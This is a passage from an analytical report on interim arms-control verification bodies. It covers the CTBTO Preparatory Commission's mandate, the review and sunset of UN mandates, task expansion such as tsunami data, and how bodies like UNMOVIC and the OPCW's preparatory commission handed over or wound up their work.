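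Israel said a strong verification system in the Middle East was one of its main considerations in deciding whether to ratify, and complained that some countries in the region had not made progress on their monitoring stations or did not supply data. Iran rejected Israel's accusations. A review of the Commission could have taken up Israel's complaint, but the conference was limited to encouraging ratification. It could record the dispute but had no procedure for examining the stations or telling the Commission to do something about them.

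The conference had evidence on the verification system's cost and performance. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) put the Commission's total budgets since 1997 at the equivalent of about $3.1 billion, around 80 per cent of it for verification. It also gave the share of data that certified stations delivered in 2024, which ranged from about 98 per cent for the network that detects low-frequency sound in the air to about 84 per cent for the auxiliary seismic stations. Members could have used these figures to decide whether the system was good enough, or which parts to repair first, but at an Article XIV conference they served only as background information.

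The secretariat also expects to reassess its station maintenance plan every six years. That technical review would be useful, but it would assume that the network should continue. The Commission's members could review whether it should, and in what form, on the same timetable without threatening closure. They could require themselves to choose between the full network, a smaller one and a different way of sharing the cost, with the existing arrangement continuing if they did not agree.

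### The 1995 decision on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, bars all but five of its parties from having nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects the nuclear material of the rest. In the 1960s some governments, including those of Italy and West Germany, were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons permanently before they knew how the treaty would work. The negotiators compromised by postponing the decision on how long it would last, as Koremenos's theory would predict.

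Article X of the treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". No single state could block the decision, and immediate termination was not an option. The treaty did not say what would happen if no option won a majority, which could have caused a serious legal dispute.

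The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. Canada proposed indefinite extension, and more than 100 states sponsored the proposal, enough for a majority. Some non-aligned countries preferred a series of 25-year periods because they feared that a permanent treaty would leave them no way to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote that would leave a resentful minority. He packaged the extension with a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles, which included completing a test-ban treaty by 1996. The conference adopted the package on 11 May without a vote, along with a resolution on the Middle East. The test-ban treaty opened for signature 16 months later.

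The same conference also had to review how the treaty had worked over the previous five years, but delegates failed to agree on a final text for that review. They sought consensus on the review, whereas they could settle the extension by majority. The extension also had fixed options, while a general assessment let every delegation add its own grievances.

The obligation to decide on extension gave states without nuclear weapons bargaining power, which they lost once they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Parties still hold review conferences every five years, but the treaty continues regardless of the outcome. Two consecutive review conferences had failed by September 2025, when Egypt raised the matter at the test-ban conference.

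The 1995 case offers limited encouragement for a contested inspectorate, because most parties wanted the treaty to continue and disagreed only about the terms. If half of them had wanted to end it, a duty to choose between extensions would not have produced such a quick settlement. An interim body would also need this kind of decision more than once, so its drafters should schedule another decision instead of letting the first review make the body permanent.

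### The support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention

A review conference can also decide whether a body survives. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2006 the parties created the Implementation Support Unit, a staff of three in Geneva, to organise meetings, encourage more states to join and handle the annual declarations governments exchange about their laboratories and research. The unit does not verify compliance, but it is the closest the convention has to a permanent secretariat.

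The parties gave the unit a term of about five years, and it continues only if each review conference renews it. They renewed it in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and the 2022 conference also added a fourth post. The current term runs from 2023 to 2027, and the next review conference must meet no later than 2027.

Because the parties decide by consensus, any of more than 180 states could end the unit by refusing to renew it. None has done so, even in 2016, when the conference agreed on little else, probably because the unit costs little and, like the 1540 Committee, does not accuse anyone.

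The threat of closure may have helped to keep the unit small. A large programme of equipment and training would be hard to justify when one government could end it at the next conference. The parties have other reasons to keep the unit small, including cost and their disagreement over whether verification is possible at all. Four people can run meetings and collect declarations, but they could hardly prepare a verification system if governments decided to negotiate one again.

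Another risk of tying a term to a meeting is that the meeting may be late. The pandemic delayed the 2021 review conference until the end of 2022, almost a year after the term agreed in 2016 was due to end. The unit kept working in the meantime. Drafters can avoid this uncertainty by setting the term to end when the next review conference ends, with a final date in case the conference never takes place.

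### Automatic renewal at the United Nations

Many UN mandates have become so routine that governments renew them with little thought. The *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review*, which the Secretary-General presented in July 2025, gives evidence that more than 85 per cent of active mandates have no instructions on review or termination.

More than 30 per cent of the subjects of General Assembly resolutions in 1990 were still the subjects of resolutions in 2024. The Assembly's agenda had 371 recurring items in the year before the report, and members discussed 215 of them every year. About one in five of the annual items led to no resolution or decision. Since 2010, more than half of the resolutions on recurring subjects have been over 80 per cent identical to their predecessors.

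The report notes that members tend to renew mandates by default even where the review instructions are clear. A clause that requires members to review a mandate may therefore only lead them to renew it with the same text. The Secretary-General can also propose terminating activities, but has seldom done so.

The 85 per cent figure includes a great many minor tasks, because "mandate" in the report generally means any request for the UN to do something, even one as small as writing a report. The figure therefore does not show how often inspectorates or expert panels lack review clauses. The Council's sanctions panels have the opposite problem, since they must be renewed every year. Repetition can be useful when a problem persists or when governments need several years of discussion to reach agreement.

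An earlier attempt to clear out old mandates failed. In 2005 governments called for a review of all mandates more than five years old, and the Secretary-General opened it with a report in 2006. That report also suggested that the Council might review the Iraq inspectors' mandate. Governments went through the mandates one by one, which became unmanageable. The 2025 report concludes that the problems found in 2006 have got worse. It recommends changing how governments write and review mandates in general, including by putting expiry clauses in new resolutions.

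### Resolution 80/251

The General Assembly adopted much of this approach in resolution 80/251 on 31 March 2026. The vote was 168 to 4, with Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia against, according to UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026).

In *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), the UN General Assembly agrees to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates (paragraph 13), but commits members to adding retirement clauses only "as appropriate" (paragraph 5). Paragraph 13 also encourages reviews every three to five years. The review clauses "could include" timelines, indicators and criteria, so a clause with none of these would still comply.

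Under paragraph 20, a mandate remains valid until the UN has fully carried it out or it expires under its own terms, unless member states decide otherwise. The mandate therefore continues if a review ends in disagreement. This is less of a problem in the Assembly than in the Security Council, because the Assembly can decide by vote and no member has a veto.

The Assembly also agreed to review its existing mandates, but paragraph 25 exempts several kinds unless members decide otherwise, including mandates that create institutions and those that concern ongoing political situations with implications for international peace and security. The mandates of most interim verification bodies would fit at least one of these descriptions.

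The exemption is reasonable because governments might otherwise use a general clear-out of mandates to attack a body they dislike. But it also excludes some of the mandates that are hardest to close, because institutions, unlike requests for reports, have staff and supporters.

The exemption does not apply to paragraph 13. If the Assembly set up a new preparatory commission, as it did for the high-seas agreement in 2024, the founding resolution should contain a review clause. If the drafters left it out, the later review of existing mandates would probably not cover the commission as an institution. The founding resolution therefore matters more for a body than for an ordinary programme.

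The resolution has limited reach outside the Assembly. It calls on other UN organs to review their own mandates, but leaves the Security Council to follow its own procedures. It has even less reach over the test-ban commission, because the treaty's signatories created the commission and the Assembly does not control its mandate.

#### The model clauses

The Assembly gave a working group until the end of May 2026 to write model review and retirement clauses. One draft clause required members only to hold a review. Another, headed "Review at defined session", also required them to determine whether the mandate should continue. The European Union's *AHWG Draft Templates and Clauses on Mandate Implementation Review* (2026), a statement of 20 May, asked for the stronger wording to become the standard and called the weaker one the minimum achievement. The EU also wanted every clause to use the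 same three options, "to continue, modify, or retire the mandate", and most clauses to offer performance benchmarks as an optional addition.

The final set, the United Nations' *AHWG Templates and Model Clauses* (2026), is dated 29 May. Four days later, Japan's delegate welcomed the removal of two options that provided only for a review, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review* (2026). This suggests the working group moved towards reviews that end in a decision, as the EU had asked.

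Governments were still far from agreeing on how to judge a mandate. At the June meeting the EU proposed asking whether the issue still needed international attention, whether the mandate produced useful results, whether anyone else was already doing the work and whether the results justified the cost. The American delegate liked these questions but expected members to disagree on the answers, and thought finding duplicates would be the easiest place to start. Looking for duplicates would do little for verification, where a body is often the only one of its kind. Pakistan wanted members to settle which mandates the exemption covered before they reviewed any.

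The model clauses are voluntary, and governments can adapt them. For an interim verification body, the "defined session" wording sets a date and a question to decide, and the benchmarks would help with evidence. Drafters would still have to name who will prepare that evidence and guarantee access to the data. Under paragraph 20, a body continues after any review that ends in deadlock, so drafters who wanted a different default would have to write their own.

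## Limits on what the body may do

Several years may pass between members' reviews of a verification body. In that time, outsiders ask the body for help and its staff find new uses for their equipment. The task limits in its mandate determine how much of this extra work it can take on.

A closed list permits only the tasks it names, while an open list gives examples, usually after "including" or "inter alia" ("among other things"), and allows similar tasks. Most mandates also state a purpose, which helps members decide whether an unlisted task is similar enough. Drafters can also forbid a particular act, limit who receives the body's data, or have the body report facts and leave the judgement on compliance to governments.

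A body can have some powers beyond those on a closed list. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that an international organisation also has unwritten powers that are essential to its duties. In July 1996 the Court set a limit on those powers when it declined to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. It held that the organisation could deal with the health effects of such weapons, but that their legality was outside its functions. An unlisted task must therefore serve the body's own purpose.

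### The test-ban commission's task list

The 1996 resolution published by CTBTO created the Preparatory Commission to carry out "the necessary preparations for the effective implementation" of the treaty and to prepare the parties' first meeting. Its tasks include writing staff rules and a first budget, drafting a manual for each monitoring technology and training inspectors. The resolution introduces most of its task lists with "inter alia" (among other things), and an appendix describes its list of verification tasks as illustrative. Paragraph 18 also lets the Commission prepare any studies and reports it "deems necessary".

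The Commission therefore has an open list of tasks within a narrow purpose. The limits on those tasks depend largely on the word "necessary", and the resolution names no outside authority to interpret it. Under paragraph 14, for example, the Commission may run the monitoring stations and the data centre provisionally "as necessary". On a strict reading, it could switch a station on only long enough to test it, while on a generous reading it has to run the whole network continuously to be sure that the network is ready. Paragraph 5 supports the generous reading by letting the Commission pay for operation and maintenance. But nothing in the resolution obliges a host country to send data continuously before the treaty takes effect, so a government that wants to withhold data can rely on the strict reading.

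The treaty sets a firmer limit on monitoring technology. Under the text published by CTBTO (2023), governments can change the number of stations by a simplified procedure, but they have to amend the treaty to add a new method, such as satellites. The Commission can recommend changes to the list of stations, and the parties would decide on them at their first meeting.

### Tsunami warnings

The best-documented addition to the Commission's work followed the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. The stations that detect nuclear explosions also record the undersea earthquakes that cause tsunamis. At a special session on 4 March 2005, the members asked the secretariat to test whether its data would help tsunami warning centres. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* described this help as a possible "additional mission".

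Members were uneasy about that possibility. In a decision reproduced by CTBTO (2005), they required any contribution to comply with the treaty and the 1996 resolution. They also noted the view that the work "must not divert or change the task" of building and testing the verification system. The secretariat had to examine the legal position, cost and confidentiality rules, and report back within about six months.

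The warning centres in the trial said the data helped them identify dangerous earthquakes and issue warnings faster. In November 2006, the members agreed to supply data continuously, as their technical committee had recommended (CTBTO, 2006).

CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007) sets strict conditions. UNESCO must first approve the warning centre. The centre may use the data only for tsunami warnings, may not pass them on, and must keep them confidential even after the agreement ends. The Commission does not charge for the data or guarantee their quality or speed, and verification always takes priority. For some seismic stations, the host country decides whether to release the data.

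These precautions for earthquake readings have a basis in the treaty, which requires the future organisation to protect information about military and civil sites and promises all data to states that join. If the Commission had published everything, it would have given non-members one of the benefits of membership and worried some of the countries that host stations.

The members had less success in making the arrangement temporary. They decided that, "due to the mandate of the Commission", the supply of data should continue until the treaty took effect, and that the parties would review it at their first meeting. The time limit on the new task therefore depended on the same event as the Commission's own closure. Twenty years later, neither the meeting nor the review has taken place.

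The Commission's voting rule also makes an added task hard to remove. If consensus failed and all 187 members voted, adding a task would take a two-thirds majority of 125 votes, and so would ending it if the original decision had no end date. As few as 63 members could therefore keep a task going after most of the others had lost interest. Members can also restrict a task by limiting its funding, but the voting rule still favours continuing existing tasks.

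The 2007 agreement notified warning centres that the Commission did not have staff on duty around the clock, but the secretariat soon described the new work in grander terms. In June 2008 the Commission's head, Tibor Tóth, told members that it was a "very important regional and national backbone" for those centres, according to CTBTO (2008). Later events gave his claim some support. CTBTO reports that the data contributed to rapid alerts around the Pacific after Japan's 2011 earthquake.

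### Growth without a clear decision

Other uses developed more gradually. Researchers have used the network's data to study whale migration, climate change and monsoon rains. The secretariat belongs to a committee of international agencies that prepares for radiation emergencies. CTBTO's *Views of the Provisional Technical Secretariat*, which commented on a draft text for a UN disaster conference, mentioned advising airlines about volcanic ash as an "emerging" possibility. More than 2,000 people took part in the Commission's 2025 science conference.

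Some of this work helps with verification, because scientists who study the data may find faults in a station or better ways to tell an earthquake from an explosion. The treaty also states that it does not restrict the exchange of data for scientific purposes. Advising airlines is harder to justify as preparation for a test ban.

The Commission's role in ratification has also changed, though less noticeably. Under the 1996 resolution, the Commission was to "follow the ratification process" and give signatories legal and technical advice if they asked for it. The annual report for 2025 lists promoting signature and ratification as one of the Commission's "two main activities". Few signatories would object to this in public, and members fund the secretariat that does it. Still, the wording of paragraph 18 covers only answering a government's questions about the treaty, not campaigning for that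 government to join.

The Commission needed no new task to detect North Korea's nuclear tests, because stations running provisionally record whatever happens. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to CTBTO (2026). After the first, on 9 October 2006, the Commission's members held a special session within four days. The next month they said the test showed the need to finish the network soon, including the stations that detect noble gases. In effect they accepted that provisional operation had become real monitoring, although North Korea had not signed the treaty.

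### What stayed closed

Despite this growth, the Commission still cannot inspect a suspicious site. Paragraph 15 covers only preparations "for the support of on-site inspections from the entry into force". The resolution does not expressly ban earlier inspections, but the treaty makes them impossible in practice, because only a party can request one and there are no parties until the treaty takes effect. The parties must also elect the 51-state Executive Council that receives the request.

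An inspection would give governments evidence that distant stations cannot. A team of up to 40 people could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, and the search could be extended by 70 days. Its sole purpose would be to establish whether a nuclear explosion had occurred and, where possible, to gather facts about who was responsible.

The treaty also leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to governments, stating that it "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". The data centre compares each event with standard criteria and screens out those that look natural or like ordinary human activity, such as mining. Its bulletin gives each event a score for how well it fits the criteria. A government can ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event, but the treaty treats the resulting analysis as that government's own product.

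This division spares the secretariat from having to accuse a government that helps pay for it. It also allows governments to reach opposite conclusions from the same data, as happened in 2026.

#### The dispute over a test in 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had tried to hide its testing by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the vibrations. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that China called the accusation groundless.

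The same day, the Commission's head, Robert Floyd, told the press that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. He also said the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but the treaty's means of dealing with smaller explosions were not yet available.

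Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement to reject the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Floyd's statement could not settle whether the alleged test took place, because the test might have been too small for the network to identify. A report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, estimated that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion of 400 tonnes would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes.

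On 17 February another American official gave the time of the alleged test and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then said in a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the official gave. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from those data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently analysed a signal from the area and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

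Floyd's second statement was more careful than his first. The first was accurate about what the network can identify, but a reader could easily take "no event consistent with" a test to mean that there had been no test. The 1996 resolution does not mention public statements about suspected tests. A secretariat that is not allowed to judge an event can still influence how others judge it by how it describes the data, so drafters who leave that judgement to governments should also specify what officials may tell the press.

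The ban on early inspections also kept the Commission from starting an inspection in this dispute. According to PISM (2026), a Polish foreign policy institute, the lack of inspections and the time that had passed made it hard to resolve the dispute objectively in favour of either government. Even an inspection might not have settled it, because a small explosion leaves limited traces and China would have had to let inspectors in.

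### The interim trade commission

The Commission's limits have at least kept it close to its original subject. An older preparatory body, by contrast, spent nearly all of its existence on work that its founding text did not mention.

In March 1948 the UN Conference on Trade and Employment in Havana adopted a charter for an International Trade Organization. Fifty-two delegations approved its *Resolution Establishing an Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization*. The Interim Commission was to work only until the new organisation's first session, according to Papers Past's *Resolutions of the Conference*, a New Zealand record of the proceedings.

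The Interim Commission's task list was much narrower than the test-ban commission's. It was to call the first session, draft an agenda and budget, study possible headquarters and prepare agreements with other organisations. It could perform other functions only if they were "ancillary and necessary" to those in the annex, as the UN Conference on Trade and Employment put it. It would cease to exist when the organisation appointed a director-general.

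That appointment was never made, because too few governments accepted the charter. The Interim Commission had finished its main task by 1949, according to the United Nations' *The International Trade Organization and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, and by 1960 governments had tacitly abandoned the organisation it was preparing.

While the charter was still under negotiation, 23 governments concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which cut import duties and took effect in January 1948. Governments gave GATT no organisation of its own because they expected the trade organisation to administer it. The United Nations' *Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization (ICITO)* records that the Interim Commission became GATT's secretariat in 1948. A later plan to create an organisation for GATT needed American acceptance and also failed.

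The arrangement became routine. In 1960, when GATT had 38 members and was about to raise its annual budget from $660,000 to $1 million, its cable address was still "ICITO GENEVA", after the Interim Commission's initials. GATT's members chose Peter Sutherland as director-general in June 1993. According to *Sutherland Named as GATT DG* (1993), in the Geneva trade bulletin SUNS, his formal post was head of the Interim Commission, which was due to meet the next morning to confirm the choice.

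The World Trade Organization replaced this improvised system in January 1995. *WTO Head Race Now Wide Open* (Raghavan, 1995) reported that it too relied on the old staff at first. The Interim Commission had been meant to prepare one meeting but had lasted about 47 years. Under a transfer agreement published by WTO (1995), it would dissolve when the WTO appointed its own staff, which the WTO planned to do by the end of June.

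The closed list did not prevent this. In 1948 somebody could have argued that looking after GATT was ancillary to preparing the organisation that would later take it over. That argument no longer worked once governments had given up on the organisation, but nobody with an interest in the matter wanted to object, because GATT's members needed a secretariat and were paying for this one. A limit on tasks has little effect if the governments that could enforce it benefit from the breach.

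### Why bodies take on more

One of the two main explanations of mandate expansion is that the cause lies inside the organisation. In *Rules for the World* (2004), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue that international organisations are bureaucracies with their own authority, which comes partly from their expertise and reputation for impartiality. Officials use this authority to define problems, and they tend to do so in ways that call for their own skills.

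Their example is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that cannot pay for their imports. Its economists came to believe that governments' domestic policies caused this problem, so they attached policy conditions to the loans. When programmes failed, the economists concluded that they had to deal with more of the economy. Staff who believe in their work can expand it this way without setting out to enlarge the organisation.

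The other explanation, principal-agent theory, comes from economics and treats the member governments as principals who delegate work to an agent, the organisation. The agent knows more about its work than the principals do and may want different things. Darren Hawkins and colleagues, who apply the theory in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), call independent action that the principals do not want "agency slack". Principals can reduce it with detailed rules, reporting requirements, careful choice of staff and control of the budget, but these controls take time and money. Slack tends to grow when the principals disagree, because they then find it harder to correct the agent.

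Both theories predict that bodies will grow, so growth alone cannot show which is right. They differ more over who starts it. If Barnett and Finnemore are right, officials should often propose new tasks or redefine old ones. On the principal-agent account, growth that members want is ordinary delegation, and unwanted growth should appear where members are divided or not watching.

| Activity | Basis in the founding text | Who decided |
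|---|---|---|
| Running test-ban stations early | Allowed "as necessary" | Signatories, in 1996 |
| Tsunami data | None specific | Members, after a trial |
| Promoting ratification | Follow the process and advise on request | No separate decision is apparent; members fund the work |
| Public comment on a suspected test | None specific | The Commission's head, in reply to the press |
| Serving as GATT's secretariat | None | Governments in GATT |

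The tsunami decision fits the principal-agent account well. Members ordered a trial, asked for legal advice, received a report and fixed the terms in a standard agreement. Officials had some influence, because they ran the trial and prepared the report that members relied on. Tóth's "backbone" speech also uses the kind of language Barnett and Finnemore would expect, but it came after members had decided.

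The interim trade commission is also a case of delegation, although the principals changed. Fifty-two delegations had approved its creation, but the smaller group in GATT gave it lasting work. The commission began serving GATT in 1948 and completed its original task in 1949, which does not fit the common expectation that staff look for new tasks once they have finished the old one. Governments needed staff, and a suitable group was already in Geneva.

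The secretariat's promotion of ratification is better evidence for Barnett and Finnemore. The secretariat describes its purpose more broadly than the text it works under does, and its officials probably see the campaign as an obvious part of preparing for the treaty. The evidence is not conclusive, because most members also want the treaty in force and may have encouraged the change. Members may stay silent because they approve, are indifferent or cannot agree on an objection, and an annual report does not show which.

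In both bodies, members approved the largest additions or at least used and paid for them. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and both bodies survived, so the sample excludes any that members closed for overreaching. But the cases do suggest that such bodies commonly grow because governments ask for additional useful work, which drafters will miss if they worry only about ambitious officials.

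### Whether added tasks help or harm

Supporters of added tasks can argue that these tasks give more governments a reason to care about the body. A Pacific island state may have little interest in seismic evidence of nuclear tests but a strong interest in tsunami warnings. Regular users would also notice quickly if a station stopped sending data.

The evidence that added tasks bring in money is weaker. The Commission gives the tsunami data away, and members froze its budget in 2025 even though it had supplied the data for almost two decades. The 1996 resolution allows voluntary contributions, which Floyd called "increasingly critical" in the latest annual report. The risk is that a donor that pays for a favourite project can change what the staff work on without a vote of the members.

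Critics worry that unclear limits give opponents a respectable reason to obstruct. A government that dislikes a finding can object that the body had no authority to make it, which is easier to defend than an objection to the evidence. The members' caution in 2005 probably protected the tsunami work from this objection, since nobody could plausibly say that the secretariat had acted on its own.

Even when a body's limits are clear, states can still have reasons to obstruct it. From 2002 the United States withheld money for on-site inspections, although the 1996 resolution expressly tells the Commission to prepare for them. Russia closed the Syria inquiry over the way it assigned blame, although the Security Council had created it to assign blame. A precise mandate deprives opponents of a legal argument, but they may still be able to block the work through votes or by withholding money.

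Members could get most of the benefits of added tasks by following the 2005 procedure and adding a review date. They would test a task, check it against the mandate, approve it by a recorded decision and review it after, say, five years. Minor work, such as a series of conferences, could end unless members renewed it. The body should keep sending tsunami data to warning centres during any disagreement, because a single failed vote could otherwise cut off a centre shortly before an earthquake.

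## What happens when the body closes

The more work a body has taken on, the more it leaves behind when its mandate ends. A sunset clause ends its legal authority on a single day. After that, its inspectors have no right to enter a site, but their files and instruments remain and suppliers still expect to be paid.

A hand-over clause should cover staff contracts, confidential records, equipment, unfinished cases and money, and name a legal successor to take on the body's debts and agreements. Records are often the hardest part, because governments may have shared intelligence with the original body for a specific purpose and may not want another body to read it. Unfinished cases are also difficult, because a successor can receive the evidence but lack the power to investigate further.

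### The chemical weapons commission's transfer

The commission that prepared for the Chemical Weapons Convention closed easily because its successor was the organisation it was created to set up. Its founding resolution had already set out where its property and functions would go. Its members settled the details in a protocol, reproduced in OPCW's *Matters Related to the Transfer of Property, Functions and Recommendations* (1997). They finished approving it in March 1997, a month before the convention took effect.

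Under the protocol, the OPCW took over all the commission's assets and liabilities, and the commission drew up an inventory of its movable property. It had bought about 15,000 items of equipment, and trainee inspectors were already using three-quarters of them. Where feasible, the commission had written its contracts so that the OPCW could take them over but did not have to.

Staff had no guarantee of a job, but those whom the new director-general appointed kept their accrued benefits, which gave them some reason to stay until the end.

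A liquidator then collected the money owed to the commission, paid its bills and kept its accounts separate from the OPCW's. The commission existed only as a legal entity until this was done, so its mandate could end in May 1997 and its creditors could still be paid.

Inspectors could not be sure of being allowed to use their own equipment. Kelle (1997), in *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, reports that the parties struggled to agree on a list of approved equipment, without which an inspected state could have rejected any item. India wanted every item to be commercially available. On the last day it accepted a compromise that let states familiarise themselves with the equipment in advance and refuse it if they had been denied that chance.

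Most of the conference's 75 or more decisions only approved what the commission had prepared, so the four years of preparation had saved the parties a great deal of work. But the disagreements that the commission's members had been unable to settle remained, and the conference left 24 issues unresolved, including guidelines for investigating alleged chemical attacks.

The transfer also reduced the number of governments that could take part in decisions, from the convention's 165 signatories to the 80 that had ratified before it took effect. Russia, Pakistan and Iran, apparently with China's support, tried and failed to win non-ratifiers the right to speak in every meeting of the conference. The protocol entitled non-ratifiers to recover their cash advances and their share of any surplus, but the equipment they had helped to buy went to the OPCW.

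The test-ban commission has a similar clause that it has never used. Paragraph 20 of the resolution published by CTBTO transfers the commission's rights, assets, obligations and functions to the permanent organisation at the first session of the treaty's parties. The commission must also recommend how to make the transition smooth.

Paragraph 20 covers only one way the Commission could end. If the signatories gave up on the treaty and closed the Commission, nothing in the resolution would settle who should receive its data, take over its contracts or look after more than 300 installed stations. They would have to negotiate all of this while closing the body, probably with less money and fewer staff each month. The drafters could easily have added a second sentence in 1996 naming a fallback custodian.

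### Winding up the Iraq inspectorate

The UN inspectorate for Iraq, UNMOVIC, had no successor. The Security Council ended its mandate with immediate effect in June 2007 and asked the Secretary-General to deal with UNMOVIC's archives and property.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC*, 14 employees remained, on contracts that ran until 10 October, to look after missile engines, artillery shells, bombs and documents. A spokesman said that most of the documents were "sprinkled in some way" with information that could help build weapons, so the staff could not simply open the files to the public or send them to an ordinary archive.

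At the end of August 2007, officials feared that UNMOVIC had left hazardous chemicals from Iraq in the UN's New York premises, where they had apparently been since 1996. According to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007), the fears seem to have been exaggerated, but the Secretary-General had to appoint a panel to investigate. A full inventory before the closure would probably have revealed the material sooner.

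The Council settled the rules for access to the files almost five months after ending the mandate. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007) sets out members' proposal to seal confidential material for 30 years and strictly confidential material for 60. The Secretary-General would then review the material every five years and could recommend its release after consulting any government that had supplied it in confidence.

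Governments and organisations such as the IAEA and the OPCW could ask for earlier access. A committee of three would consider each request and send its recommendation to the Council, where any member could block it by objecting. According to Security Council Report, the Secretary-General had decided by June 2008 to fill the committee with senior officials from the UN's disarmament, legal and political departments.

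These precautions protected dangerous information and confidential sources, but they also made the archive hard to use. UNMOVIC had much easier access to its predecessor's files. According to Trevor Findlay's article for the Arms Control Association, it analysed them while waiting for Iraq to admit its inspectors and used them to decide which sites to visit first. A new inspectorate for Iraq would have needed permission to use the archive in this way.

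By November 2007 the UN had transferred $25.1 million of UNMOVIC's remaining money to the Development Fund for Iraq. It had kept $12 million, about as much as UNMOVIC had spent in a year, to pay outstanding bills and the costs of closure. Anything left over was also to go to Iraq.

Nobody took over UNMOVIC's unfinished work. Its acting head warned that more than 350 missile engines and over 7,900 items with both civilian and military uses might remain in Iraq. The IAEA could still inspect nuclear material under a separate treaty, but no international inspectorate covered Iraq's missiles or any biological weapons programme.

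#### The experts and the standing body

UNMOVIC also left behind a roster of 383 trained experts and standing arrangements with 11 laboratories. Findlay argued for a permanent UN body that would take over both. It would investigate for the Secretary-General or the Security Council, and governments could invite it in to show they were complying with their obligations. Canada and Japan, neither then on the Council, also wanted the UN to have a stronger standing capacity. The case was strongest for biological weapons and missiles.

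The Council could not agree even on the modest option of keeping a roster of experts. Resolution 1762 provided for the archives, the property and the money but not for the experts. In his final report in June 2008, more than three months after the last main contracts had ended, the Secretary-General still suggested that it would be useful to find practical ways to preserve their experience.

The UN could seal the documents for 60 years, but it could not preserve the inspectors' skills that way. A roster is cheap to maintain but loses value quickly without training. If a tenth of the 383 experts had retired, changed careers or lost touch each year, about 226 would have been available after five years and 134 after ten.

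### Replacements built elsewhere

When a veto closes a body, the body's supporters may rebuild it somewhere the veto does not apply. They did this after Russia closed the UN's Syria inquiry in 2017 and again after it closed the expert panel on North Korea in 2024.

| | Chemical attacks in Syria | Sanctions on North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier body closed | November 2017 | 30 April 2024 |
| Replacement created | June 2018 | October 2024 |
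| First report | April 2020 | May 2025 |
| Gap from closure to first report | 29 months | 13 months |
| Legal basis | Decision by the OPCW's member states | Agreement among 11 governments |
| Membership | 193 states belong to the OPCW | 11 states |
| Access | Syria first cooperated in the fifth investigation | Participants' own information and open sources |
| Output | Five reports by January 2026 | Three reports by September 2026 |

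#### The OPCW's investigation team

On 27 June 2018, in a conference where no government has a veto, the OPCW's member states gave it the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks. Its new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019 (OPCW, 2026), more than a year and a half after the UN inquiry closed.

In April 2020 the team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017 (Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020)). In its fifth report, in January 2026, the team blamed the same air force for dropping a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The attack injured 35 people identified by the team and affected dozens more, according to EEAS's *Syria* (2026).

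Both attacks happened while the UN inquiry still existed, so the OPCW's team did recover old cases. But the finding on Kafr Zeita came more than nine years after the attack. By then, witnesses' memories had presumably faded and the site had changed.

Access improved only after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Its successor cooperated with the team in the fifth investigation, the first time Syria had done so (Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026)). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the OPCW has also resumed inspections and confirmed that Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such effort since 2014. Because the OPCW is permanent, it had inspectors available once the Syrian government was willing to receive them.

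The new team has the backing of a broader membership than the 15-member Security Council, but in some ways it has less authority than the UN inquiry had. The Council created that inquiry unanimously and could order sanctions based on its findings. The OPCW created its team under Western pressure, and the team's findings cannot oblige the Council to act. When the first report appeared, the OPCW's director-general said that any further action was up to the organisation, the UN Secretary-General and the international community (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Regime Responsible for Chemical Attacks, Finds Watchdog*).

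#### The eleven-state team for North Korea

No permanent organisation was available to take over from the North Korea panel. Instead, eleven countries created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team published its first report seven months later, according to the South Korean news article *다국적 제재 모니터링팀(MSMT), 출범 7개월 만에 첫 대북 보고서 발표* (유, 2025).

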